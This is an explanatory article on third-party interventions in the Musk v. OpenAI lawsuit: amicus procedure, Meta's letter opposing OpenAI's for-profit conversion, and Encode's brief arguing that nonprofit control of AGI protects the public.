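# Amicus briefs and third-party interventions in Musk v. OpenAI

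## The lawsuit and the ways an outsider can be heard in it

*Musk v. OpenAI* is a federal lawsuit about whether OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, may move away from its origins as a charity. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it more than $44 million, left its board in February 2018 and sued on August 5, 2024. While the case was pending, a youth group, twelve former OpenAI employees, AI researchers, the rival company Meta, and state and federal officials tried to affect the result, though none of them had a claim in it. Several of them argued that the public has its own stake in who controls artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Musk lost at trial. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, an advisory jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge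 accepted the finding. His antitrust claims remained, and the judge sent them to mediation that summer, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

The case goes by two names. Musk's filings use *Musk v. Altman*, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while the heading of the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, uses *Musk v. OpenAI*. Both names refer to No. 4:24-cv-04722-YGR, where YGR stands for Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the presiding judge in Oakland.

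Musk amended his complaint on November 14, 2024, expanding it to twenty-six claims. The amended complaint added as plaintiffs Shivon Zilis, who had sat on OpenAI's board from 2019 to 2023, and xAI, Musk's AI company and a competitor of OpenAI. The plaintiffs sued Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, OpenAI and twenty of its affiliates, Microsoft, and Reid Hoffman and Deannah Templeton, whom they accused of linking the Microsoft and OpenAI boards. They wanted Rob Bonta, the Attorney General of California, as a fellow plaintiff, but listed him as a defendant because he had not yet answered them.

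Most of the outsiders became involved because of the claim for breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is a legal relationship in which assets must serve a stated charitable purpose. Musk argued that he gave his money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, so nobody may now use that money to build an ordinary business. He relied on a set of emails as proof because no signed gift agreement exists.

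### OpenAI's structure in late 2024

OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California. Under its certificates of incorporation, it exists for charitable and educational purposes and is "not organized for the private gain of any person". For its first years it ran on donations. In a December 27 post, OpenAI (2024) put the cash it had raised that way at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. By 2019 its leaders thought they needed about $10 billion, far more than donations could bring in, and set up a for-profit subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit.

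The charity kept control through a chain of companies. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the charity's board sat at the top, and the charity wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit side. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in the for-profit side, which included the capped-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC. The directors responsible for the charitable mission therefore also had final authority over the business. The operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

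OpenAI proposed to change this in the December post. It explained that investors at the scale it now needed wanted ordinary shares, so it would turn the for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The charity would receive shares in the PBC at a value set by independent advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It was less clear what would happen to the charity's control. OpenAI wrote that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", but CalMatters, a California news site, noted that the company had stopped short of announcing that control would move to the for-profit. Encode, the youth group, read the plan as moving control there.

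A charity's directors owe their duties to its purpose, while the directors of a public benefit corporation do not owe a member of the public a duty just because that person has an interest in the company's stated benefit, under the Delaware statute quoted in Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024).

OpenAI changed the plan before trial. It announced on May 5, 2025, that the nonprofit would control the PBC and hold a large share of it (OpenAI, 2025). The final version came on October 28, 2025. In it, the charity is the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Outsiders' filings from before May 2025 address the earlier plan.

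On November 29, 2024, Musk and Zilis (2024) asked the judge for four orders that would last until the case ended (*Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). Three concerned overlapping boards, business deals in which a defendant had a financial interest, and pressure on investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors. Request no. 3 addressed the restructuring, seeking a ban on "furthering the conversion of OpenAI, Inc. to a for-profit enterprise" or transferring its material assets. Encode supported only that request.

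### Routes for a non-party

Someone who is not a party to a lawsuit has no general right to be heard in it, however much the outcome matters to them. An outsider can still be heard in five ways, which differ in who has to agree and in what the outsider can do afterwards.

The lightest way for an outsider to be heard is an amicus brief, a "friend of the court" brief that a non-party offers to help the judge decide. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure contain no rule on such briefs in trial courts, so each judge decides whether to accept one, usually on a motion for leave to file with the proposed brief attached. Encode's motion collects the case law. District courts have "broad discretion" over amici, a phrase from Gonzalez Rogers's own 2020 decision in *Levin Richmond Terminal Corp. v. City of Richmond*, and they have generally used it with "great liberality". The Ninth Circuit, the federal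 appeals court for the western states, has described the classic role of an amicus as assisting in a case of general public interest. The parties' consent helps but is not essential. Musk's side consented to Encode's brief, but OpenAI, Microsoft, Hoffman and Templeton did not. Microsoft filed an opposition, and the judge still allowed the brief.

Applicants tend to cite the cases that favor them, but courts can also refuse a brief at their discretion. The same judge later rejected the former employees' brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues then before her.

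An amicus can argue law, point out consequences that the parties have no reason to dwell on, and quote public documents. It cannot add a claim, demand documents, question a witness or appeal. Nothing in an amicus brief is evidence, because nobody has sworn to it and neither side can cross-examine its author. A judge may find the brief persuasive on what a statute means but cannot use it to decide a disputed fact. Encode mostly avoided this problem by relying on statutes, court decisions, opinion polls and OpenAI's published statements.

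Disputed facts normally need a witness. Someone who saw what happened can sign a sworn declaration or testify at trial, and an expert can give an opinion, but in practice a party has to put them forward. An outsider who testifies gives up control, because lawyers choose the questions and the other side can cross-examine. Gonzalez Rogers was strict about the need for witnesses with Musk's side too. xAI tried to use three newspaper articles to prove that OpenAI had told investors not to fund its competitors. She gave the articles little weight because they were hearsay, and noted that xAI had admitted it could not produce a declaration from any investor to confirm the theory.

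Formal intervention gives an outsider the largest role, because it makes the outsider a party. Under Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court must admit someone who has a right to intervene under a federal statute. It must also admit someone whose interest in the property or transaction is at risk, unless an existing party adequately represents that interest. It may admit someone whose claim or defense shares a question of law or fact with the case. The applicant has to file a pleading that sets out their claim or defense, which a group whose only interest is public safety would struggle to write.

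Judges sometimes allow intervention for a narrow purpose. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Intervene and Unseal Corporate Disclosure Statement* (2024) let the journalist Jacob Silverman enter a case against Twitter solely to have one document unsealed. In Musk's case, Encode, the Delaware Attorney General and the former employees all asked to be amici, so their filings are "interventions" only in a loose sense. Law360, a legal news service, lists no motion to intervene among the injunction-stage papers.

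The federal government has its own way to be heard, a statement of interest that sets out its view of the law. A statute, 28 U.S.C. § 517, allows the Justice Department to send a lawyer into any court to attend to the interests of the United States. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a statement of interest in Musk's case. It concerned antitrust law, in particular boycotts and overlapping boards, according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*.

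An outsider can also bypass the court and write to a state attorney general. Anyone may do so, in any form and with any facts, and the attorney general need not answer. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote repeatedly to the attorneys general of California and Delaware after OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in 2023. It wanted OpenAI to lose its nonprofit status and whoever took control to pay for that control, with the money going to an entirely separate nonprofit. Encode later asked for something quite different. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, put the price at $30 billion or more, CalMatters reported.

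### What the judge weighs, and when

A preliminary injunction is an order that stops a party from acting while the case is pending, and American courts treat it as an exceptional step. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) the Supreme Court required the applicant to show four things:

1. it is likely to succeed on the merits;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
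3. the balance of equities, roughly the hardship on each side, tips in its favor;
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit applies these elements on a "sliding scale", so a stronger showing on one may offset a weaker showing on another. An applicant that raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply its way and it also shows likely irreparable injury and a public interest in the order. At a minimum, the applicant must have a fair chance of success or raise questions serious enough to require litigation.

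Under either version of the test, the applicant must show that an injunction is in the public interest, and an amicus can help with this. Encode cited a 2009 Ninth Circuit decision, *Stormans v. Selecky*, for the principle that the public interest becomes relevant when an injunction's impact reaches beyond the parties. Musk's lawyers had also argued that an injunction would serve the public interest, partly on safety grounds, citing departures of employees with safety responsibilities and the use of OpenAI's products by cybercriminals. But xAI stood to gain from anything that slowed OpenAI down, and the same argument plausibly carries more weight from a group with no commercial interest in the outcome.

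Such a brief cannot establish the first element, the existence of a charitable trust, because whether a handful of emails created one does not depend on how dangerous AGI might be. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers denied request no. 3 because she considered the existence of a trust a toss-up.

A defendant who moves to dismiss argues that the facts alleged in the complaint, even if true, break no law. The judge assumes those facts are true and decides whether they satisfy the elements of a claim. She does not balance hardships or consider the public interest, and with few exceptions she looks at no evidence from outside the complaint. An amicus may still help on a legal question, such as who can sue over a charity's assets, but arguments about the risks of AI, which bear directly on an injunction, are irrelevant to a motion to dismiss.

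The two groups of amici met different tests because they filed at different stages of the case. Encode filed while the injunction motion was pending. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the former employees' motion on April 11, 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). By then the judge had denied the injunction, and OpenAI and Microsoft were asking her to dismiss the claims, according to the case history in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

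### Why attorneys general are the usual enforcers

A charity has no shareholders who can sue when directors misuse its money, and its beneficiaries are an open-ended public (all of humanity, in OpenAI's account of its mission) with no obvious member to sue for the rest. State law therefore gives the job of suing mainly to the attorney general. Two attorneys general have this role for OpenAI, Delaware's because OpenAI, Inc. is incorporated there and California's because it has its headquarters there. On December 6, 2024, a California deputy attorney general, Christopher Lamerdin, wrote to OpenAI that its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" and asked what they were worth and how it planned to transfer them. The office would not discuss an open investigation with CalMatters, which reported the letter.

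Private plaintiffs can sue over a charity's conduct only as an exception. Section 5233 of the California Corporations Code allows the attorney general to sue over self-dealing by a charity's directors. If the attorney general is also a party, the suit may be brought by the charity itself, a member suing in its name, a director, an officer, or a "relator" (a private person whom the attorney general has authorized to sue). Musk and Zilis were no longer members and nobody had made them relators, so Gonzalez Rogers dismissed their self-dealing claim for lack of standing, the legal right to bring it. But she accepted Musk's standing as a donor on the charitable trust claim for purposes of the injunction motion, following what she called a modern trend in trust law. By mid-April 2025, Bonta's office had declined to join the suit.

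An amicus is even less able to enforce anything, which helps explain why so much outside effort went to the two state officials. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* called them OpenAI's "primary regulators" and urged them to protect its charitable purpose. Both officials eventually reached agreements with OpenAI, and Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company, as Not For Private Gain noted in a later update.

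### The interventions by date

| Date | Who | What | Addressed to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 6, 2024 | California Attorney General | Letter with questions on the restructuring | OpenAI | Agreement with OpenAI, October 2025 |
| December 12, 2024 | Meta | Letter opposing the conversion | California Attorney General | Agreement with OpenAI, October 2025 |
| December 27, 2024 | Encode | Motion for leave, with amicus brief | Federal court | Judge granted leave; she denied the injunction on March 4, 2025 |
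| Winter 2024–25 | Delaware Attorney General | Amicus brief | Federal court | Judge granted leave; she denied the injunction on March 4, 2025 |
| January 2025 | Justice Department and FTC | Statement of interest on antitrust law | Federal court | Judge denied the antitrust requests on March 4, 2025 |
| April 11, 2025 | Twelve former OpenAI employees | Motion for leave, with amicus brief | Federal court | Judge refused leave |
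| By mid-April 2025 | California Attorney General | Decision not to join the suit | Musk | Musk objected in a court filing |
| April 2025 | Not For Private Gain | Open letter | California and Delaware Attorneys General | Agreements with OpenAI, October 2025 |

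## Meta's letter to the California Attorney General

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wrote to California Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 12, 2024, asking him to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI needed Bonta's approval to carry out its plan, Fortune reported. Meta did not send the letter to the court, so it was not a brief in Musk's case and Gonzalez Rogers had no reason to rule on it. The Wall Street Journal reported on the letter the next day, according to Jaiswal's *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit*.

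### From charitable assets to private gain

Meta wrote that OpenAI had raised billions of dollars under a nonprofit mission and now wanted to change its status "while retaining all of the benefits". Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too* quotes Meta's accusation that OpenAI was "taking and reappropriating assets it built as a charity" for "potentially enormous private gains". Meta also asked Bonta to look into OpenAI's past conduct as a nonprofit.

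This is the best-supported part of the letter. It relies on the same rule that Bonta's deputy had raised with OpenAI six days earlier, that a charity's assets belong permanently to its purpose. Still, a charity can ordinarily sell what it owns, provided it gets a fair price and spends the proceeds on its purpose. Meta's accusation therefore holds only if OpenAI's charity was going to give up its stake for less than it was worth, and in December 2024 nobody outside the company knew the price.

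Meta also argued that if OpenAI's model was valid, "non-profit investors would get the same for-profit upside" as investors in ordinary companies and also receive "tax write-offs bestowed by the government."

A hypothetical example shows the advantage Meta had in mind. Two founders each raise $10 million. Founder A sells half of her company to investors for the full amount. Founder B sets up a charity and collects $4 million in tax-deductible gifts, then raises the other $6 million from investors. His donors pay tax at 40 percent, so their gifts save them $1.6 million at taxpayers' expense, which lowers the net cost to his backers as a group to $8.4 million. Each founder ends up with a for-profit company worth $100 million. If B's backers also hold half of his company, their $50 million stake is worth almost $6 for each dollar it cost them, compared with $5 for A's backers.

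But donors receive no shares for their gifts. A payment that buys shares is an investment, so it doesn't qualify for a charitable deduction. B's donors get only their tax saving. His investors paid $6 million with no deduction. If they bought at the same price as A's investors, they own 30 percent of the company, worth $30 million, which is the same $5 for each dollar that A's investors got. One person could make a gift and separately buy shares, but couldn't get both benefits on the same dollar.

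The remaining 20 percent of B's company is the share investors would have received if they had provided the $4 million. The outcome depends on who receives that share.

| | Founder A | Founder B, charity paid in full | Founder B, charity paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised from investors | $10 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Raised in gifts | none | $4 million | $4 million |
| Tax the government gives up | none | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
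| Investors' final stake | $50 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Charity's final stake | none | $20 million | nothing |
| Founder's final stake | $50 million | $50 million | $70 million |

If the charity gets its 20 percent, B is no richer than A, but if it gets nothing, B has turned other people's gifts into $20 million of his own. Meta describes this danger accurately in its first argument, about charitable assets, but blames the wrong people in its second. The unfair gain comes from underpaying the charity and has little to do with investors' tax returns.

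OpenAI's finances also differed from B's. Gifts were 40 percent of what B raised, but the $137 million OpenAI had received in donations was about 2 percent of the $6.6 billion it raised in a single funding round in 2024. Those gifts mattered more than their size suggests because they came at the start, before there was a product to sell. Meta was right that the investors stood to gain the "same for-profit upside" as anyone else, because exchanging their capped interests for ordinary shares would remove the limit on their returns. A fair price for the charity would have to include the returns above the cap that it was giving up, which are hard to value for a company whose founders talked about building AGI.

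### Copycats, and Musk as the public's representative

Building on its argument about investors, Meta warned that letting OpenAI convert could lead to a wave of start-ups that are "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable". It predicted "seismic implications for Silicon Valley".

Founders would copy OpenAI only if it were profitable to start as a nonprofit and convert later. On the figures above, it is profitable when the charity receives too little in the conversion, so OpenAI's conversion would set a bad precedent if it were underpriced but a rather harmless one at full price. Meta's warning is therefore a good reason for an attorney general to be strict about the valuation, but a weaker reason to forbid conversion altogether.

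The nonprofit form also has drawbacks for founders. SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms joins forces with Elon Musk to try to block OpenAI's* (2024) reported that investors in the $6.6 billion round could take their money back if OpenAI failed to become a for-profit company within two years. A start-up that began as a charity would face that sort of pressure, along with questions from at least one attorney general. But Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that nonprofit status can give start-ups an advantage, especially in attracting investors. He thought the outcome of Musk's lawsuit would probably affect how other companies set themselves up.

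Meta wanted Bonta to take "direct action", but it also supported Musk in the letter, writing that he and Zilis were "qualified and well-positioned to represent the interests of Californians". This mattered because Musk's side was then trying to recruit Bonta as a fellow plaintiff. Bonta later declined.

Musk was reasonably qualified, since he had known OpenAI from the inside and had given it a great deal of money. But he also owned a competitor, and he may not always have objected to a for-profit. On December 13, the day after Meta's letter, OpenAI published documents from its early years as evidence of this. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a for-profit structure in 2017, had a public benefit corporation registered on September 15 of that year, and walked away when he did not get majority equity and full control. SiliconANGLE described an email in which Musk told another co-founder, Ilya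 Sutskever, that he should "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though it cautioned that the documents were unverified. If OpenAI's account is right, Musk's quarrel in 2017 was over who would control the for-profit, which weakens Meta's recommendation of him as the guardian of a charity.

### No argument about safety

The passages that Jaiswal, SiliconANGLE and Engadget quoted from the letter concern charitable assets, tax, investors and competition among start-ups. Meta does not claim in any of them that AGI is dangerous or that a nonprofit board would handle it more carefully, and it could have made the same complaint about a charity that had nothing to do with AI.

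Meta's letter supports the claim that OpenAI could not simply take a charity's property, but it offers almost no support for the claim that nonprofit control protects the public. The letter bears on safety only indirectly, because OpenAI's charity exists to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and a rule that ties its assets to its purpose also ties them to that goal. Public protection depends on who controls the technology. If OpenAI had paid its charity generously but moved all authority over the technology to a board that answered mainly to shareholders, Meta's argument about private gain would lose most of its force, while anyone worried about who decides when a dangerous system is ready for release would be just as worried as before.

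Meta may have left safety out of its letter because it also develops advanced AI, and no nonprofit controls it. An argument that such work needs nonprofit control would have applied to Meta too.

### Meta's interest and OpenAI's answer

Meta had spent billions of dollars on its Llama language models, which competed with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and SiliconANGLE noted that two of Meta's biggest rivals, Microsoft and Apple, had close ties to OpenAI. Blocking the conversion would have put OpenAI's funding at risk just when Meta was trying to catch up. Mueller thought Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Musk both had a vested interest in holding OpenAI back. The rivalry intensified in 2025, when Meta formed a superintelligence team and hired former OpenAI employees. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg to help him finance xAI’s* that Altman claimed Meta had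 offered $100 million signing bonuses.

As a competitor, Meta stood to gain from any plaintiff who slowed OpenAI down, so its judgment about who could speak for Californians deserves little weight. Meta's commercial interest doesn't make the legal point about charitable assets wrong, and a competitor is often the party with the money and the motive to raise it.

Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, replied that the nonprofit would survive any restructuring and would get "full value" for its stake in the for-profit. This directly answers Meta's strongest argument, because a charity that gets full value has lost no money. Taylor did not promise that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The two companies argued about price and hardly discussed whether a charity should hold authority over AGI.

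Bonta's office did not immediately comment on the letter, and no public response to it is known. His inquiry was already under way when Meta wrote to him. OpenAI's lawyers also sent him a letter, which defended the restructuring and attacked the company's critics, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Despite Meta's request, Bonta let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 under an agreement with OpenAI. No public evidence suggests that Meta's letter affected the terms.

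### Musk, Zuckerberg and the bid for OpenAI

On February 3, 2025, less than eight weeks after the letter, Zuckerberg texted Musk, who was then running the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to offer help taking down posts that threatened its staff. Musk replied by asking whether Zuckerberg was "open to the idea of bidding on the OpenAI IP" with him and some others. Zuckerberg suggested that they discuss it live, and Musk said he would call the next day. Rogelberg (2026), in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match, they were*, took the exchange from court exhibits that became public in March 2026.

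That same month, Musk and a group of investors sent a four-page letter of intent offering $97.4 billion, all in cash, for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Fortune (2025) listed xAI and six investment firms, including Baron Capital Group and Valor Management, among the backers, but did not list Meta. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer, which the company called a "sham bid" meant to disrupt its fundraising. In August 2025, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk had to face a counterclaim based partly on the bid.

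The bid further weakens Meta's recommendation of Musk. While he was arguing in court that nobody was allowed to turn the charity's assets to private use, he was trying to buy them with a group of private investors. Amelia Martella, who directs the Corporate Law Center at Fordham University, told Rogelberg that she did not necessarily disagree with Musk that the restructuring was bad for humanity, but that he was probably also trying to control all the successful AI companies. She called it "a mixed motive for sure". The offer may still have helped the charity, because a cash bid of $97.4 billion would have made it harder for its directors to defend a much lower figure as "full value".

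To find out how far Meta had been involved, OpenAI served it with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, on June 18, 2025. OpenAI later subpoenaed advocacy groups that had criticized it. Meta objected on July 2, and after four discussions failed to settle the dispute, OpenAI asked the court on August 21 to order Meta to comply. According to Quartz, the request covered Meta's communications with Musk, its discussions with other bidders, and its internal messages about any actual or possible bid. Techzine's *Musk approached Zuckerberg to buy OpenAI together* reports that OpenAI also asked for communications about its own restructuring, which could plausibly have included the letter to Bonta.

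The filing also made the approach to Zuckerberg public. Musk had disclosed it in sworn answers, CTV News reported, and OpenAI acknowledged that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed the letter of intent.

OpenAI had a fairly good argument for relevance. In an order of July 9, the court had already found that Musk's bid mattered to the claims going to trial first, because the bid might be inconsistent with his theories of liability. Meta answered that the request was "overly burdensome" and that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk. It also argued that its files could hold no evidence of "coordination", since it had not joined the bid. That does not follow, because a company can discuss or encourage a bid without joining it. Meta's argument that OpenAI should go to Musk was stronger for messages between Meta and Musk, since he would have had copies. He would not have had Meta's internal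 discussions, and Meta said it was difficult to see how those were relevant at all.

Musk's lawyers sided with Meta in a filing on August 26. They said OpenAI already had the bid documents from Musk and xAI, and they objected to what they called "expansive discovery". OpenAI replied that its requests covered "weeks, not years", Reuters (2025) reported. OpenAI added that if Musk's side had mostly discussed the bid orally, as his lawyers claimed, it had an even greater need to question him and the other bidders under oath.

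A magistrate judge denied OpenAI further discovery into the bid and ruled that any inquiry into Meta's and Zuckerberg's part in it had to wait, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

But OpenAI already had some of Musk's texts with Zuckerberg and put them on its list of trial exhibits. Musk's lawyers tried to keep them out, arguing that they had "nothing to do with Musk's claims" and would only turn jurors against him. Musk also asked the judge to exclude evidence about xAI and the bid. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) denied most of that request on the ground that his credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue".

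At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers produced a text from December 2024 in which Zuckerberg told Musk that someone at Meta had "leaked" the letter to the Attorney General. SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know That AI* (2026) relays this from the San Francisco Chronicle's courtroom report. The text suggests that Zuckerberg was happy for Musk to know whose side Meta was on, but it is thin evidence that the two men had planned the letter together.

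## Encode's brief and the researchers who backed it

Encode filed its motion and proposed brief on December 27, 2024, about two weeks after Meta's letter. It argued that the charity's control over AGI protected the public and that no payment could make up for losing that control. Encode cared more about who would make the decisions than about what the charity should get in return for its assets, which Meta and OpenAI argued over.

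### The filing

The court stamped Encode's brief (docket no. 72) December 27, so Encode's lawyers filed it within about a day of OpenAI's post on the restructuring, which they cite. But Encode (2024) announced on Sunday, December 29, that it had filed the brief that day. Gizmodo's *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Against OpenAI* put the filing on Monday, and SiliconANGLE's *Encode and the ‘godfather of AI’ join Elon Musk’s bid* (2025) reported it as news on January 1.

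Sneha Revanur founded Encode and was its president. The group had more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries and worked on deepfakes, children's safety online and oversight of algorithmic weapons. It had also co-sponsored SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to take extra steps against catastrophic risks. Encode told the court that it was "uniquely qualified" to represent the public because young people will inherit the world that OpenAI's technology shapes. That description is generous, since nobody had appointed Encode to represent the public and two attorneys general already had that role by law. But unlike Musk, Encode had no competing product to sell. Its lawyers, from Raines Feldman Littrell, certified that no party's counsel had written any of the brief and that only Encode and its counsel had paid for it. OpenAI later subpoenaed the group.

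Encode supported only request no. 3, on the restructuring, and took no position on Musk's antitrust dispute. Musk's side consented to the brief, and the defendants who gave Encode a substantive answer refused. Apparently only Bonta's office did not give one. Law360 lists Microsoft's written opposition among the injunction papers, but neither Gizmodo nor SiliconANGLE reported Microsoft's reasons.

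Microsoft had itself filed as an amicus in *Epic v. Apple*, an antitrust case over Apple's app store. Gonzalez Rogers (2024) had allowed it to do so that April, along with Meta, Spotify, Musk's X Corp. and others, citing her discretion under Ninth Circuit precedent and the outsiders' "perspectives" on Epic's motion. She accepted Encode's brief as well, in an order that also let Musk respond to a brief from the Delaware Attorney General. Her permission placed Encode's brief properly before her but did not oblige her to agree with it or discuss it.

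### AI safety as a public interest

Encode started from *Stormans v. Selecky* and added two cases in which the public interest helped decide whether to grant an injunction. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), the Ninth Circuit overturned a refusal to grant an injunction, partly because one would serve the public. In *Softketeers v. Regal West* (2019), it upheld an injunction after the trial judge made a similar finding.

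To show that AI safety is such an interest, Encode quoted a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Altman and the other signatories called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Encode added that disinformation, algorithmic bias and job losses are reasons to want safe AI even for people who don't believe in the extinction risk. It also cited a late-2023 Pew survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a second poll it cited, by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 86 percent of voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

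Altman's signature was the most useful of these, because OpenAI could hardly tell a judge that the public had no stake in AI safety after its chief executive had signed a statement about human extinction. The polls were less useful. The institute behind the second one advocates AI policy, and one of its questions repeated the extinction statement almost word for word (70 percent agreed). Neither result that Encode cited concerned nonprofit control of OpenAI. A voter who worries about AI might still prefer a rich OpenAI to a poor one, or fear that slowing it down would help a less careful company.

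The main gap in this part of the brief is that Encode did not compare OpenAI's safety record with those of its competitors. Request no. 3 would have restrained OpenAI but not xAI, Meta or Google. If OpenAI was more careful than they were, an order that hurt its fundraising could have made the public less safe. It is easy to accept that the public has an interest in AI safety, but Encode still had to show that this injunction would serve that interest, and for that it needed its argument about directors' duties. Gonzalez Rogers later took a different approach, making the public interest depend on whether a charitable trust existed.

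### What the directors would owe, and to whom

Encode argued that OpenAI's board already had a legal duty to keep AGI safe, based on two Delaware cases and OpenAI's Charter. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which concerned a charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control such a body "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets" because its founders set it up for a limited charitable purpose and not for business in general. In *Gassis v. Corkery* (2014), a lower Delaware court read *Oberly* to mean that a charity's board owes fiduciary duties to the charity's beneficiaries, meaning legal duties to act for their benefit. OpenAI's Charter declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity.

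Encode then discussed PBC directors' duty to balance different interests under section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law. It mentioned only the public benefit and the stockholders' financial interests, leaving out the interests of other stakeholders, which OpenAI also listed when describing the PBC form in its December post. Those stakeholders presumably include people whom an unsafe AI system might injure, so PBC directors have to give them some weight.

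Encode overstated the effect of section 365(b) a little when it concluded that PBC directors "owe no duty to the public at all" and that OpenAI's duty to humanity "would evaporate". Directors must still do the balancing the statute requires; subsection (b) only stops members of the public from claiming that directors owe it to them personally. The subsection also protects directors who put safety first. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to stockholders if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. A PBC board could therefore delay a dangerous product at great cost and have a good defense.

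The main difference between a public benefit corporation and a charity is that a charity's directors must put its mission ahead of profit, while the corporation's directors can choose whether to do so. This matters most when safety is expensive, which is also when Encode most feared harm.

Encode's argument about what the charity's mission requires was weaker. It described OpenAI's charity as "bound by law to ensure the safety of advanced AI". The US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the certificates of incorporation in its injunction order, and the quoted passages do not mention safety. They provide for funding AI research, for technology that "will benefit the public", and for making that technology open source "when applicable". Encode took the reference to safety from OpenAI's website, its 2017 registration with California, and its 2022 tax return, which describes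 AI that "safely benefits humanity". These are decent evidence of how OpenAI understood its purpose. But *Oberly* ties directors to the purpose for which the charity exists, and a purpose of benefiting the public gives them wide discretion. It surely rules out knowingly causing a disaster, but a board could still decide in good faith that the public gains more from early release than from another six months of testing.

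### Whether the duty makes anyone safer

Encode was defending an arrangement with a mixed record. The nonprofit had controlled OpenAI's business since 2019. Musk's lawyers had cited the departure of employees with safety responsibilities as a reason for an injunction, but those employees left while the nonprofit was in charge. In November 2023, the board used its greatest power when it fired Altman, then took him back within days. Its legal authority over him had not changed, but most of the staff had threatened to leave.

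Even so, OpenAI's own complaint about nonprofit control suggests that it had some effect. According to All Things How, a technology site, the company objected that the structure kept its directors from giving direct weight to what its funders wanted. Encode valued the structure for the same reason. Both sides agreed that the restructuring would give investors' interests more weight, but they disagreed about whether that was dangerous. There are too few companies of this kind to settle the question by comparing their results. Musk himself had started xAI as a public benefit corporation in March 2023, so he was a strange plaintiff to support if the directors of such companies cannot be trusted with AGI.

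Enforcement is a separate problem. The attorney general can enforce the duties of a charity's directors. For a PBC, section 367 of the Delaware law lets only stockholders with at least 2 percent of the shares sue over the balancing duty (in a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less). Investors with a stake that large will rarely sue to make a company give up profit for more testing.

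Encode's argument about the duty to humanity is strongest as an argument about the powers of attorneys general. As Encode read the December plan, an attorney general would have kept authority over the charity but lost the power to hold the people running the technology to a charitable purpose, because the charity would no longer have been running anything dangerous. Not For Private Gain later described the plan in similar terms, as an ordinary PBC beside "an entirely separate nonprofit" whose philanthropy had no explicit connection to AI safety.

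How much the public would have lost depends on whether an attorney general would ever use the power. Delaware Attorney General Kathleen Jennings said in 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Neither she nor Bonta had sued OpenAI over safety when Encode filed. The threat of a lawsuit can still affect a board's behavior, though outsiders can't easily tell when it has.

### OpenAI's case for capital

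OpenAI's best answer to Encode is in its December post, which appeared before Encode's brief. Fortune (2024) quoted the company's argument that the world was building "a new infrastructure of energy, land use, chips, data centers" and AI systems, and that OpenAI had to change to take part. OpenAI also argued that the for-profit's success would pay for a nonprofit that was "well funded" and "better sustained".

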